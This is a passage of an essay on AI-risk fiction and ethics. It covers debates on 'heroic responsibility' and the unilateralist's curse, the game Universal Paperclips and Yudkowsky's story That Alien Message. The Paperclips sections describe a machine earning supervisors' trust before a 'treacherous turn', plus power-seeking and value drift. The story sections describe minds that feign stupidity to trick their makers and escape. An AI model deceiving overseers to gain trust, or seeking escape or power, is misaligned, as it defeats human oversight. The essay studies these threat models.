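The speaker replied that neglect has done far more harm than overreach. Rich people who ignore poverty, and voters and officials who ignore dangers from AI, make few visible mistakes because they don't attempt anything. The speaker had also never heard of anybody leaving a good job because it wouldn't solve everything. According to the speaker, whether to depart from normal behaviour depends on how well things will go by default and on how easy it is to do good without doing harm. Someone who expects things to go badly by default has more reason to do so.

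In the same discussion, commenters brought up four men from the twentieth century as possible models:

- Chiune Sugihara, a Japanese diplomat in Lithuania, issued thousands of visas to Jewish refugees in 1940 against his government's instructions.
- Oskar Schindler, a German factory owner, protected more than a thousand Jewish workers.
- Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.
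- Vasily Arkhipov, another Soviet officer, opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine during the Cuban missile crisis.

These are good examples of people who refused to use their roles as an excuse, but they are weaker support for taking on the whole of a vast and uncertain problem. Sugihara and Schindler could see whom they were helping. Petrov and Arkhipov prevented harm by declining to take a drastic step. By most accounts, Arkhipov's courage was effective because a rule prevented the captain from acting without his agreement.

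### The nurse who doubts the diagnosis

Both sides of this argument have used a hospital ward as a test case. In October 2014 Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a nurse who wrote on LessWrong as Swimmer963, started a long discussion of what heroic responsibility would mean in her job. If a nurse sees that a patient's symptoms don't fit the doctor's diagnosis, her formal duty is to record the symptoms, tell the doctor and carry out the treatment.

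One critic thought that heroic responsibility would have a nurse press the doctor to reconsider every time she suspected a mistake, even though she doesn't know the doctor's job better than the doctor does. If every nurse did this, they would get in each other's way and burn out within a year. The critic preferred the principle of subsidiarity, under which the person best placed to do a job leads and others support them. The nurse spends more time with the patient, so she is best placed to watch the symptoms. She could ask the doctor what she should expect to see, and not see, if the diagnosis is right.

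A defender answered that the critic had imagined a hero with unlimited time. The nurse is responsible for staying alive to help her patients, but that doesn't mean she should grow her own wheat in case the baker makes a mistake. She has to decide whom to trust and how much. If the doctor then gets it wrong, she can't say "you should have got it right", only that she trusted the doctor too much.

Up to this point, both sides would have her do much the same thing. Asking the critic's question takes a minute, and if she is mistaken, the doctor can tell her why. Her choice is harder if the doctor brushes her off. She could ask a senior nurse or another doctor to check her reasoning before anyone acts on it, or she could quietly withhold a drug she thinks is wrong. Harry's speech gives her a reason to persist, which is often what a patient needs, but nothing in it explains that withholding the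 drug is far more dangerous than asking a colleague. She needs medical knowledge and the hospital's rules to recognize that.

A third group of commenters thought the question was badly posed, since a good hospital arranges its work so that no patient's life depends on one nurse choosing to be heroic. This is true of hospitals, which have had a long time to learn from their mistakes. But alignment had no such system in 2010, so advice to rely on one would have been little use to a newcomer.

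The critic had called Harry's advice useless, but he eventually conceded that some people plainly should do more. His example was an assistant football coach at Pennsylvania State University who reported a child abuser to his superiors and, in the critic's telling, did nothing further when little came of it. The critic still thought that the coach had lacked a sense of when an organisation is likely to fail, particularly when it has to act against a respected member, and that a stronger feeling of responsibility wouldn't have given him one.

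### Ten people and a 5% chance of error

One person acting alone can be careful, but the risk changes when many people each decide for themselves whether to do something that would affect everybody. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV and has to decide whether to publish. Most think publishing is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, so the others can no longer keep it secret.

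The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that an act really would be harmful, that ten people are each able to do it, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. Each refrains with a probability of 0.95. The chance that all ten refrain is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. So the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or about 40%.

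With twenty people, the chance that at least one goes ahead by mistake rises to 64%, even if all of them are well-meaning and right 95% of the time. For a group of ten to get that risk back down to 5%, each member would have to be wrong only about 0.5% of the time. Voting is a much easier remedy. If the ten were each still right 95% of the time but acted only when at least six were in favour, the chance of going ahead by mistake would be about three in a million.

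These figures depend on the errors being independent, and people who have read the same books and attend the same parties will share some errors. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance that somebody acts would fall to 5%, but a vote would no longer help, because they would all vote the wrong way.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position rely less on their own judgement and give more weight to what the group would decide. This conflicts with Harry's speech as most readers remember it. Someone who believes that other people's disagreement is no excuse for inaction is more likely to act against the group's judgement, as the scientist at the conference did.

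The same calculation also supports the defenders. Suppose that ten clerks see the manacles going to the Congo and each has a 5% chance of doing anything about it. The chance that at least one does is again 40%, but this time a higher chance is better. If the clerks had needed a majority to act, nobody would have heard from Morel. Acting alone is most defensible when a mistaken alarm does little harm and others can check it, as they could check Morel's, and least defensible when one person's mistake would be irreversible for everyone else.

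### Wei Dai's argument about the laboratories

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, thinks the AI companies are in the second situation. He started from an objection another user had raised years earlier. If many people take heroic responsibility for their own values, a few with destructive values could ruin things for everyone, because destroying is easier than helping. Dai extended this objection to biased beliefs, arguing that someone who wants to save the world but has misjudged how to do it can do as much damage as someone who doesn't care.

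Dai then applied heroic responsibility to AI, arguing that several laboratories are racing to build superintelligence and are in effect imposing it on humanity without consent or political legitimacy. Their leaders each think, or at least say, that trying to save the world justifies this. Dai believes that heroic responsibility, "or something equivalent" that didn't come from Yudkowsky's writing, contributed to this situation. He added that the idea would seem to justify Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in fighting the board that dismissed him in 2023, if Altman believed the board was obstructing the company's mission.

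Dai instead proposes assuming that people will stay biased and limiting the damage through institutions such as boards, courts and informed consent. These work partly because people disapprove of anyone who ignores them. If the public comes to admire those who do whatever it takes, it gives up its moral basis for criticising them.

One defender replied that the heads of the big laboratories are not acting on this ethic. In the defender's view, most of them want power and influence, which is different from taking responsibility. People who care about a problem tend to stay with it for years and turn down money or prestige that would distract them, whereas people who want power move to whatever cause is fashionable. The defender also argued that a founder who comes to think an AI company is harmful can't shut it down at once. The founder would have to either spend years dismantling it or leave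 and let somebody else take over.

Another defender pointed to Yudkowsky's insistence on keeping firm moral rules even when the stakes are enormous. In *Project Lawful*, a later story he co-wrote, a character's rules are "not for sale at the price point of failure". In HPMOR, the Gryffindors' last resort is to do what is right whatever happens to them, but joining a reckless race puts other people at risk. Altman's fight with his board doesn't need a special ethic to explain it, since founders often fight their boards.

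A third commenter suggested keeping heroic responsibility but adding a rule against actions that some notable group would consider very harmful. Dai thought this untested and risky. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky first proposed building a friendly AI to take over the world and make it safe. If Yudkowsky misapplied his own idea, somebody should explain what went wrong before more people try to apply it.

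Dai's argument is hard to assess as an account of why the race began. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building very capable AI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. That is evidence that Yudkowsky had influence, but not that chapter 75 did. The claim is also nearly impossible to refute because it includes "something equivalent", and people decided to break rules for the greater good long before HPMOR. The first defender's claim is no easier to test, because it rests on impressions of what powerful people privately want.

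Dai is more persuasive about what happens when an idea spreads. The defenders are right that Yudkowsky's rules are part of his ethics, but the passage that people quote doesn't include those rules. In it, Harry says that following the school rules isn't an excuse.

In November 2025, the LessWrong user Dumbledore's Army took a milder view in *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, arguing that the ethic makes people try harder at whatever they already believe in, so its good and bad results might cancel out. One reader agreed about the results but still admired people who act on their beliefs, as long as they also take care to check that those beliefs are true.

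### The Zizians and Caroline Ellison

In the argument over Dai's view, one commenter suggested not advertising too loudly that people should optimise for what they believe is good, because somebody unstable will hear it and become radicalised. The commenter's example was the Zizians, a group that prosecutors have linked to several killings. Its members had turned against MIRI and CFAR, and held beliefs that most HPMOR readers would find bizarre, including a theory that the two halves of a brain can be different people with different morals. If the story influenced them, it was one influence among many.

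Caroline Ellison, reportedly another fan of HPMOR, ran Alameda Research, a trading firm that spent billions of dollars belonging to customers of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She pleaded guilty to fraud in 2022 and was sentenced to two years in prison in 2024. At the trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded both companies, she testified that he didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted his utilitarian ethics, and that working with him had made her more willing to do both. Critics of heroic responsibility fear that it has a similar effect, but Ellison attributed the change in herself to Bankman-Fried's influence.

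These cases aren't enough to work out how dangerous the book is. That would require knowing how many people have read it, how many of them went on to commit serious crimes, and how many similar people committed such crimes without reading it. Page views don't even show how many people have read it, since one fan may account for hundreds. Both cases are also famous because they are extreme. They show that admiring HPMOR, like admiring most books, doesn't prevent someone from doing terrible things.

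### Overwork and burnout

The evidence on burnout consists of personal accounts. In the HPMOR Podcast notes, the writer describes holding to heroic responsibility while watching the news every night, and says that it "ended up damn near breaking me". The writer still calls it the gold standard, though only gods could live up to it. One person who had worked on AI risk recalled being encouraged to take on more of the problem, and then feeling very bad about having accepted responsibilities that nobody could have met. That person had also greatly overestimated their control over other people, and so felt at fault for what those people did.

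Holly Elmore, who campaigns against building superintelligence, describes a similar trap in *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*. She gets angry with herself for failing to persuade more people. The feeling looks like compassion and duty, but she calls it "a delusion of omnipotence". *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* also calls the hope of fixing AI risk single-handedly delusional, and recommends doing a small part and accepting that it may not be enough. *Path to victory*, written in 2026, keeps a role for heroic responsibility but doubts that more than a very few people or groups could take it on for the whole problem. It proposes dividing the work among people with different levels of ability and commitment.

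These accounts can't show how often heroic responsibility makes people ill, or whether it does so more than a demanding job does. People who already blame themselves for things may be especially drawn to it. The podcast's writer mentioned an inherited tendency to mental instability, and the person who had worked on AI risk thought personality was probably part of the cause.

People with anxiety have drawn different lessons from heroic responsibility. The critic in the nurse discussion, who has an anxiety disorder, said that people with such disorders, perhaps 10 to 18% of adults by his estimate, hear Harry's speech as an instruction to blame themselves for everything. A defender who also struggled with anxiety reasoned that if exhaustion makes people worse at helping, then taking responsibility for the outcome requires rest, and taking on too much is irresponsible.

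## How Universal Paperclips makes the player act as the machine

A player of *Universal Paperclips* spends several hours ignoring every consequence of their actions except the number of paperclips, whereas someone who takes heroic responsibility tries to answer for all of them. The game is a white browser page of buttons and numbers, with a black strip at the top for short messages. It has no characters and hardly any pictures. The first button is labeled "Make Paperclip", and each click adds one to the count.

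Frank Lantz cast the player as the AI in Bostrom's thought experiment, but the opening screen doesn't show this. For the first hour or so, the game is about running a small business.

### Selling paperclips

Every clip uses an inch of wire, wire costs money, and the money comes from selling clips. The player chooses the price. Price and marketing together determine "public demand", which governs how quickly the stock sells. The rule in the game's script amounts to this:

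public demand (%) = (8 ÷ price in dollars) × 1.1^(marketing level − 1) × campaigns

At the starting price of 25 cents and the lowest marketing level, demand is 32%. Halving the price doubles demand. Each new marketing level costs twice as much as the last but raises demand by only 10%, so players soon look for something better. A slogan multiplies demand by 1.5, a jingle by 2, and "Hypno Harmonics", which influences customers with sound, by 5. With all three, a price of 24 cents at marketing level 7 gives a demand of 886%. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI* describes reaching that same figure after buying Hypno Harmonics, and being unable to tell what it meant for the world at large.

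Clicking is slow, so the player buys AutoClippers, each of which makes one clip a second. The first costs $5. After that, a player who owns n of them pays 5 + 1.1^n dollars for the next. The table shows how long a new AutoClipper takes to earn back its price if every clip sells for 25 cents, ignoring upgrades and the cost of wire.

| AutoClippers owned | Price of the next one | Time to earn it back |
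|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.00 | 20 seconds |
| 10 | $7.59 | 30 seconds |
| 25 | $15.83 | 1 minute |
| 50 | $122.39 | 8 minutes |
| 75 | $1,276.90 | 85 minutes |

The rising cost of AutoClippers is barely noticeable for a long time, but eventually it makes buying more of them pointless. The 75th AutoClipper, however, unlocks a project for building MegaClippers. The first MegaClipper costs $500 and does the work of 500 standard AutoClippers, so it could earn back its price in four seconds if there were enough demand for paperclips. MegaClippers also get more expensive. Once a player owns five, the next costs over $1,400, according to Universal Paperclips Wiki's *MegaClippers*. Pecorella's *The Math of Idle Games* describes the same pattern across the genre, with costs growing exponentially while output grows only in proportion to the number of machines. Players are therefore always waiting for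 the next kind of machine, which usually arrives just as they are losing patience with the current one.

### Computing power before paperclips

At 2,000 clips the game displays the message "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification enabled", and the player can start adding processors and memory. Processors produce "operations", and memory limits how many the player can store. When memory is full, idle operations can turn into "creativity". The player spends operations and creativity on projects, many of which have no obvious connection with paperclips. The machine writes a limerick, learns human language, trades shares and runs tournaments of simple strategy games to get better at predicting other minds.

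Players act out instrumental convergence when they seek computing power, which they want because nearly everything that raises the number of paperclips requires operations. The fan-maintained Universal Paperclips Wiki advises players who want to finish quickly to buy no AutoClippers until the machine has quantum computing, and to make clips by hand or with a program that clicks for them until then. Players who follow this advice hardly invest in paperclip production for a long period at the start, because doing so lets them fill the universe with paperclips sooner.

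*Cookie Clicker* (2018), a mathematics paper, finds something similar in an earlier, simpler clicker game about baking. The best strategy for a player who cares only about cookies is to spend them on better production as fast as possible, then stop buying and wait.

The VICE reviewer connects this with AI scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any AI would develop drives towards self-preservation, self-improvement, efficiency and hoarding. The reviewer points out that people who play games already know these drives, because following them is how one gets good at *Civilization*. *Universal Paperclips* is thus an easy introduction to an idea that can sound far-fetched in a philosophy paper. The game isn't independent evidence for the idea, though, because Lantz decided what operations could do and could have made extra processors useless.

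### Earning trust and spending it

Human supervisors control how many processors and how much memory the machine may have by awarding points of "trust", each of which allows one more processor or unit of memory. The machine earns points for output at 3,000 clips, then 5,000, 8,000 and 13,000. Every later milestone is the sum of the two before it, so the gaps soon become enormous. A machine that relied on output alone would earn its hundredth point at about 573 sextillion clips (573 followed by 21 zeros).

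The player needs 100 points to finish the first stage, so it pays to be helpful. A cure for cancer earns 10 points, world peace 12 and an end to global warming 15. A cure for male baldness earns 20. Smaller projects and two business takeovers bring the total from projects to 66. On the wiki's figures, a player who has made about 196 million clips has another 26 points from output and has spent one on Hypno Harmonics, which leaves 91. The usual way to get the last nine is to give the supervisors money. The first "token of goodwill" costs $500,000 and each one after it costs twice as much:

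0.5 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = $255.5 million

The final gift costs more than the other eight put together. By then money has few other uses, so players hand it over cheerfully.

At 100 points the player can release the HypnoDrones, which the project list has described as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". The screen flashes so much that *Play as an AI who makes paperclips* (2017), a discussion thread opened the day after the game came out, warned people sensitive to flashing. A message reports that all of Earth's resources are available for making clips. Trust, money and public demand no longer matter.

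The player acts out deceptive cooperation, in which a system behaves well only while it needs people's approval. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the moment the good behavior ends a "treacherous turn". Lantz said in PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before* that he had in mind from the start that the player would do wonderful things to prove their loyalty and then "throw all of it under the bus" as soon as they could. Yudkowsky, who told Wired he had lost some hours to the game, thought Lantz had got this part right. The AI builds its drones but holds them back until it is ready, and there is no long war with humanity because the AI is too clever to start one it might lose.

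The cures only become available after a project called Coherent Extrapolated Volition, named for the Yudkowsky proposal that also appears on the mirror in HPMOR. In the game, the machine works out what people want and uses the answer to please its supervisors. It evidently understands people well enough to bring about world peace, but this doesn't change its own goal. That is a reply to an objection people sometimes make to the paperclip story, that a very intelligent machine would surely understand what its makers had meant.

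Most first-time players, however, aren't deceiving anybody. They don't know what the HypnoDrones will do, and they cure cancer because it is next on the list and earns 10 points. A player on a second run may do the same things in the same order while planning the betrayal from the start. The supervisors would see no difference between the two players. Researchers face a similar problem when they try to judge a system's goals from its good behaviour, although Lantz doesn't seem to have mentioned this parallel.

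### Turning the Earth into wire

At the start of the second stage, the screen shows 6 octillion grams of available matter (a 6 followed by 27 zeros). Lantz told Wired that he tried to work out how many grams the Earth contains, and this figure is about right. Harvester drones collect the matter, wire drones turn it into wire, and factories turn the wire into clips, all powered by solar farms. The player spends paperclips to build this equipment, including the ones that people bought in the first stage, so presumably the machine has taken those back.

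Growth is uneven. The first factory costs 100 million clips, the second a billion and the seventh 15 trillion. But once the player has 50 factories, a project makes each new one multiply the output of every factory by 1,000, and the planet disappears within minutes. Drones can "think" as well as work, and thinking produces extra processors and memory. At one point the wiki recommends setting 95% of them to think, so the player is still putting computing power ahead of paperclips.

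This stage presents the idea that an AI could destroy people without being hostile to them. Lantz gives the player no enemy to fight on Earth and no button for killing anybody. People are part of the 6 octillion grams of matter. Schmalzer (2019) observes in *The Ontology of Incremental Games* that the screen displays only statistics that help with making paperclips. In the first stage, humanity appeared as a demand percentage because demand limited sales. The percentage disappears once demand no longer limits anything, and a player busy balancing drones against solar farms may not notice for some time.

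To leave Earth, the player needs 5 octillion clips and large amounts of stored power and computing. Players usually get the last of the clips by dismantling their solar farms and batteries.

### Probes that stop wanting paperclips

In the third stage, the player launches self-copying probes at 100 quadrillion clips each. The player divides a limited number of points among speed, exploration, replication, protection from hazards, and the building of drones and factories. Lantz calls these points trust too. Acting as the machine, the player now has to decide how far to trust the probes, as the supervisors once had to decide how far to trust the machine.

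More trust makes the probes more capable, but each increase brings a warning that the risk of "value drift" has risen. Some probes stop caring about paperclips and become Drifters. When there are a million of them, they start fighting the loyal probes, and the player has to learn combat.

A tiny failure rate is enough to cause a war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 probes keep doubling and one in 10,000 drifts at each doubling. After ten doublings, there are only about 200 Drifters among a million probes. The number of Drifters passes a million at the 23rd doubling, when there are more than 8 billion loyal probes. The player can reduce the rate by giving the probes less trust, but then they copy themselves more slowly or radiation destroys them before they get anywhere.

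This stage is about how hard it is to keep a goal intact while passing it on to many successors. It also puts the player on the human side of the alignment problem for the first time, since the player needs the agents but has too many to supervise. Drift through copying is perhaps the least realistic part, since computers can copy a program exactly and check the result. Drift seems more likely when a system redesigns itself or trains a successor, or when copies keep learning in different places. Lantz's rule partly allows for this, because the rate of drift depends on how much trust the probes have.

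The player can even turn grief into a resource by building a monument to the probes lost in the war. The monument takes 50 nonillion clips to build and earns 50,000 "honour", which goes towards raising the limit on trust.

### The last hundred clicks

For hours the screen shows 0.000000000000% of the universe explored. The figure then rises, slowly at first, and reaches 100% within a few more hours, or much sooner for an efficient player. One player, whose times HackerNoon published, made 10,000 clips in 11 minutes, 100,000 in under half an hour and a million in a little over an hour. The player released the HypnoDrones in under two hours and had used up the universe after 4 hours and 5 minutes. The clip count has nine digits around the time the drones are released and 56 at the end. Between those points it grew tenfold about every two and a half to three minutes on average, whereas growing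 from 100,000 to a million had taken more than half an hour. Lantz told GamesBeat that people have no natural grasp of exponential growth, and that a good clicker lets them feel the weight of it.

When the matter runs out, the player receives a message from the Emperor of Drift, who speaks for the defeated probes. The Emperor points out that the machine has nothing left to do and offers it exile in another universe, where it can carry on. A player who accepts starts again with a small bonus, such as 10% more demand for paperclips.

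A player who refuses wipes out the Drifters, and then the only raw material left is the machine itself. The player dismantles the probes, drones, factories, strategy engine, quantum computers, processors and finally the memory, and the panels disappear from the screen one by one. At the end, only the original button remains, with enough wire for about a hundred clips. The final count is 30 septendecillion clips, a 3 followed by 55 zeros.

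The VICE reviewer felt fear and grief at this point, and compared the vanishing panels to body horror. The ending also completes the argument about instrumental goals. Self-preservation and computing power were valuable only while they led to more paperclips, so a consistent paperclip maximizer gives up both once they no longer do. Accepting exile is harder to interpret. The reviewer read it as treating the goal as a game to keep going for pleasure. Arguably, though, a paperclip maximizer should accept at once, because another universe full of matter would let it make more paperclips.

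### Persuasion by rules

The game designer and theorist Ian Bogost introduced the term "procedural rhetoric" for persuasion through a game's rules rather than its words or pictures. *Universal Paperclips* gives the player a harmless goal and rules under which seeking power helps achieve it. Without having read any argument about AI, the player then does what an essay might claim a machine with a harmless goal would do, and seeks power.

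Bogost also made a clicker, *Cow Clicker* (2010), as a parody of Facebook games. Players click on a cow and then wait six hours to click on it again. Schmalzer reports that more than 50,000 people were playing within a few months, many of them sincerely. Lantz, a friend of Bogost's, suggested ways to make it more fun, and Bogost told him that he was missing the point. Rules can evidently get people to do something without leading them to the conclusion the designer intended.

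In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Frank Lantz* (2018), Lantz said he wanted players to fall completely under the spell of an arbitrary goal, then lean back and wonder what else in their lives was like that. He called this a double movement. Any clicker game could absorb players in an arbitrary goal, since nobody has an outside reason to make the number go up, but the theme of Universal Paperclips was meant to make them step back and reflect. When the interviewer asked whether average players take such lessons away, Lantz conceded, "Maybe I'm painting a picture of something that's not really happening."

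Players' absorption in the game, at least, is well documented. Rock Paper Shotgun's writer had meant to take only a quick look. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* quotes late-night texts from a friend who had sore eyes and was close to curing cancer in the game. Wired's reporter put too few points into memory and was stuck for hours before reaching the HypnoDrones. Lantz admitted this was a design flaw and told him how to get more memory by editing the game's code. The reporter cheated as soon as he could and went on to destroy the game's world.

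Schmalzer explains the effect with Natasha Dow Schüll's research on slot machines. Gamblers told Schüll about a trance they call the "machine zone", in which worries and even awareness of the body fade. Clicker games produce something like it because the numbers keep rising faster and faster with almost no effort. In most games the player's role has little to do with the computer running the game, but in Universal Paperclips both are instructed to make paperclips.

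Many players apparently notice the harm they are doing quite early and continue anyway, because the next upgrade is close and nobody real will get hurt. GamesBeat's *This paper clip sim will cause your next existential crisis* says that the darker signs become noticeable around the middle of the game. Rock Paper Shotgun's writer was already guessing that society might be collapsing while people could still buy paperclips, and hardly anyone can have thought HypnoDrones were harmless, given their name. The VICE reviewer describes being slightly scared and laughing at the same time. The game is therefore a good way to feel the pull of a goal, but it is weak evidence of how the same people would behave if the paperclips were real.

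### Capitalism, Amazon and other clickers

Many players come away thinking about capitalism rather than AI, because for most of the first stage they run a company that hypnotises its customers, buys out its rivals and bribes its overseers. The HackerNoon article treats the goodwill tokens as lobbying and the monopoly as Amazon's, and ends by calling for binding agreements to keep engineers honest and responsible. Rhizome's reviewer calls Bostrom's thought experiment a horror story about accumulation and complains that Bostrom never discusses the economic system behind the AI race.

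The change of rules after the HypnoDrones counts against reading the whole game this way. A capitalist would presumably be sorry to see money abolished, but money was never the machine's goal, and it spent its $255.5 million on gifts. Rhizome's reviewer partly concedes this, remarking that players have to retrain themselves early on to put paperclips before wealth, but answers that they are still just accumulating numbers. When PCGamesInsider.biz suggested to Lantz a similar reading of the game as a critique of consumerism, he agreed that the theme was there but said he was not trying to convey a specific message. He was interested more generally in the gap between what people can do and what they should do.

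Schmalzer prefers to see *Universal Paperclips* as a game about games and computers. On this reading, the machine that takes itself apart for wire resembles clicker games, which strip other games down to little more than a rising number. Several clickers are openly satirical, such as *Candy Box 2*, which makes players buy the options menu. Schmalzer also doubts that anyone can really learn what it is like to be a computer from a screen of buttons built for human eyes and hands. Lantz would probably not mind, since he told Y Combinator that a game gets its meaning from the gap between it and the thing it represents. He compared this to a painting of a horse, which nobody wants to have to feed.

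These readings are compatible, and the rules support all of them to some degree. The Rhizome review is more awkward for anyone who hoped the game would teach alignment. The reviewer had played for many hours and knew Bostrom's work, but still asked how likely it was that such an advanced AI would fail to interpret its creators' intentions. In the game's first stage, the player's own machine interprets them perfectly well. A careful player can therefore act out the difference between understanding a goal and sharing it, and still overlook that difference when writing about the game.

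### Players who became researchers

Wired reported that 450,000 people played *Universal Paperclips* in its first 11 days, most of them to the end. If one in 10,000 had gone on to work in AI safety, that would make 45 people, or about 4% of the field in 2025, and some of them would probably have mentioned the game. But no alignment researcher seems to have said publicly that it brought them into the field. A few may have entered that way without writing about it, and for others the game may have been one influence among several.

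One player, the filmmaker Alberto Roldán, followed a Facebook link to the game and was entranced. He contacted Lantz about turning it into a feature film.

The contrast with HPMOR is not very surprising. HPMOR's readers had five years to follow Yudkowsky's links and meet one another, while a game of *Universal Paperclips* takes an afternoon and ends with short credits. Players who wanted to know more had to find Bostrom's work themselves or read a review that explained the thought experiment, as Wired's and VICE's did.

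People who already worked with AI also enjoyed the game. Somebody posted a parody of it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Interns and machine-learning engineers replace the AutoClippers and MegaClippers, and one upgrade is a set of plagiarised conference papers. At 50 trust, the player has built an artificial general intelligence and must choose between giving it away and profiting from it. Either way, the player then sees the same question about whether that was the right decision. The jokes depend on knowing who Andrew Ng and Andrej Karpathy are, so the author evidently wrote it for people in the field.

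## Short stories that each carry one argument about AI

Most short stories about dangerous AI take less than an hour to read, while HPMOR takes weeks and *Universal Paperclips* takes an afternoon to play. They usually have room for only one main argument. This makes them easier to check, because a sceptic can look for the place where the author simply decided what would happen next.

### Three frames of a falling apple

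Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, published in May 2008 as part of the Sequences, is about how much a fast mind could work out from very little data. It takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's talent. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. The changes are evenly spaced only when seen from Earth, so something has evidently aimed them there.

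People write the changes down as a string of bits. The bits fall into groups of 32, and neighbouring groups are very alike. After about four and a half hours, the message starts roughly repeating itself at bit 16,385. Since 16,384 bits make 512 groups of 32, this suggests a picture with 512 cells to a row. The stars stop after 256 rows, a month and a half after they began:

32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte

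The picture changes by noticeably different amounts from side to side and from top to bottom, though a flat picture should change about equally in both directions. After years of argument, two theories remain. One holds that the picture is a projection of objects in a space with five dimensions, three of one kind and two of another, and the other that it is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. To avoid fooling themselves, researchers show the first 32 rows to bright students who have never seen the data, and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

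A second picture arrives ten years later. It fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and looks nothing like the automaton's next step. A third arrives ten years after that. Physicists then have to revise their equations heavily, because one picture can show only where things are and two show how fast they are moving, but it takes three to show whether their speed is changing. The fourth picture adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

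Yudkowsky then breaks off the story to claim that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but Einstein's would be "under direct consideration". He reasons that each bit of data can rule out, on average, up to half of the remaining possibilities, so ten bits could pick out one possibility in 1,024, and twenty bits one in about a million. A single picture has four million bits. Much of a picture is repetitive, which lowers the limit on how much can be learned from it, but he thinks human scientists still come nowhere near that limit.

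In the second half of the story, the pictures turn out to be frames of a film that, over thousands of years, shows tentacled creatures trying to teach the viewers the word "rock". The humans conclude that the aliens are rather dim and that they themselves live in a simulation on an alien computer. They decide to pretend to be stupid too. Once the aliens have explained how to reply, the humans persuade them to provide internet access, then trick one of them into mixing vials that arrive by post. The vials contain the first stage of a set of tiny machines, and the humans take over.

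All this takes three alien days from the first conversation, or half a billion human years. If an alien day is as long as ours, the humans think about 61 billion times faster than the aliens:

500,000,000 × 365 ÷ 3 ≈ 61 billion

| Event | Human time | Alien time at that ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between two pictures | 10 years | 0.005 seconds |
| Cracking the alien version of protein folding | About a century | 0.05 seconds |
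| Learning alien psychology and getting online | 3.5 million years | 30 minutes |
| The whole escape | 500 million years | 3 days |

The humans stand in for an AI, and the aliens for its makers. By the time readers notice this, they have spent several pages admiring the scientists and are probably on the machine's side, so the humans' deception seems sensible, even cautious. An essay could state the ratio of thinking speeds in one line, but few readers would feel what it means to wait a million years for somebody to finish a sentence.

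However, the comparison assumes a good deal about the AI. The humans keep a single purpose for half a billion years, and they want to get out. Yudkowsky also makes them both cleverer than real people and faster than the aliens, but a machine might have only one of these advantages.

### What a webcam can't see

In April 2023 the pseudonymous physicist titotal replied to the claim about the apple. titotal takes the claim to be that three frames would make Newton's law of gravity look likely, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a decent chance. titotal agrees that the first few frames would teach the machine a great deal, including that objects exist in three dimensions and can accelerate. But later frames mostly repeat earlier ones, so each adds less.

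A bigger problem is that the frames contain the wrong information. According to Newton, any two masses attract each other, but two falling apples don't visibly do so. Suppose each has a mass of 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart. The force between them is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

In ten seconds, this force would move each apple by just over a nanometre. (titotal gives a figure more than ten times smaller, apparently having forgotten to divide the force by the apple's mass, but no webcam could detect either distance.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between two balls in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and a box to keep out the wind, so nobody could do this experiment by accident.

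The falling apples would look the same to the machine if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship, or if the floor pulled on everything above it. To prefer Newton's explanation, the machine would have to assume there is an object off screen about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in view. It would have even less reason to choose general relativity, since the classic evidence for it came from a slow drift in Mercury's orbit and a slight bending of starlight near the Sun. titotal also reveals that both pictures in the essay, an apple and a field of grass, are computer graphics made without programming in either theory.

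titotal's reading is stronger than Yudkowsky's wording, as titotal partly admits. On the weakest reading, the machine merely thinks of general relativity, which is plausible but not very impressive, because a mathematician could write down the equations without seeing an apple at all. One can add on Yudkowsky's behalf that the equations are short, so a machine that tried simple theories first would reach them early. But it would also have to guess that there was a camera, a planet and an apple, and describing those takes far more than describing a law of gravity.

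A summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* makes the more modest claim that people could deduce something like Galileo's law of constant acceleration from a frame or two. This claim is much easier to defend, although measuring acceleration from positions alone takes at least three frames.

Yudkowsky's own plot supports part of the objection. Once the humans are online, they read a handful of alien physics papers and learn a great deal from the experiments that millions of years of thought had not taught them. He makes things easier for them with the tiny machines, which they design in simulation and which then simply work. A real AI might need many rounds of laboratory tests, and those would take as long as usual however fast the AI thought.

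Heninger and Johnson also question the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited, since it would still have to obey the laws of physics (*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, 2023). These limits do not make such a machine safe. titotal points out that a real AI would have far more data than two pictures, and doubts that anyone will find the limits of an AI with only two pictures reassuring.

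### Crystal Nights and the price of evolving a mind

A month before *That Alien Message* appeared, the magazine Interzone published *Crystal Nights*, by the Australian novelist Greg Egan (2008). It is also about minds that think far faster than their creators, but Egan was mainly interested in what the creators owe those minds.

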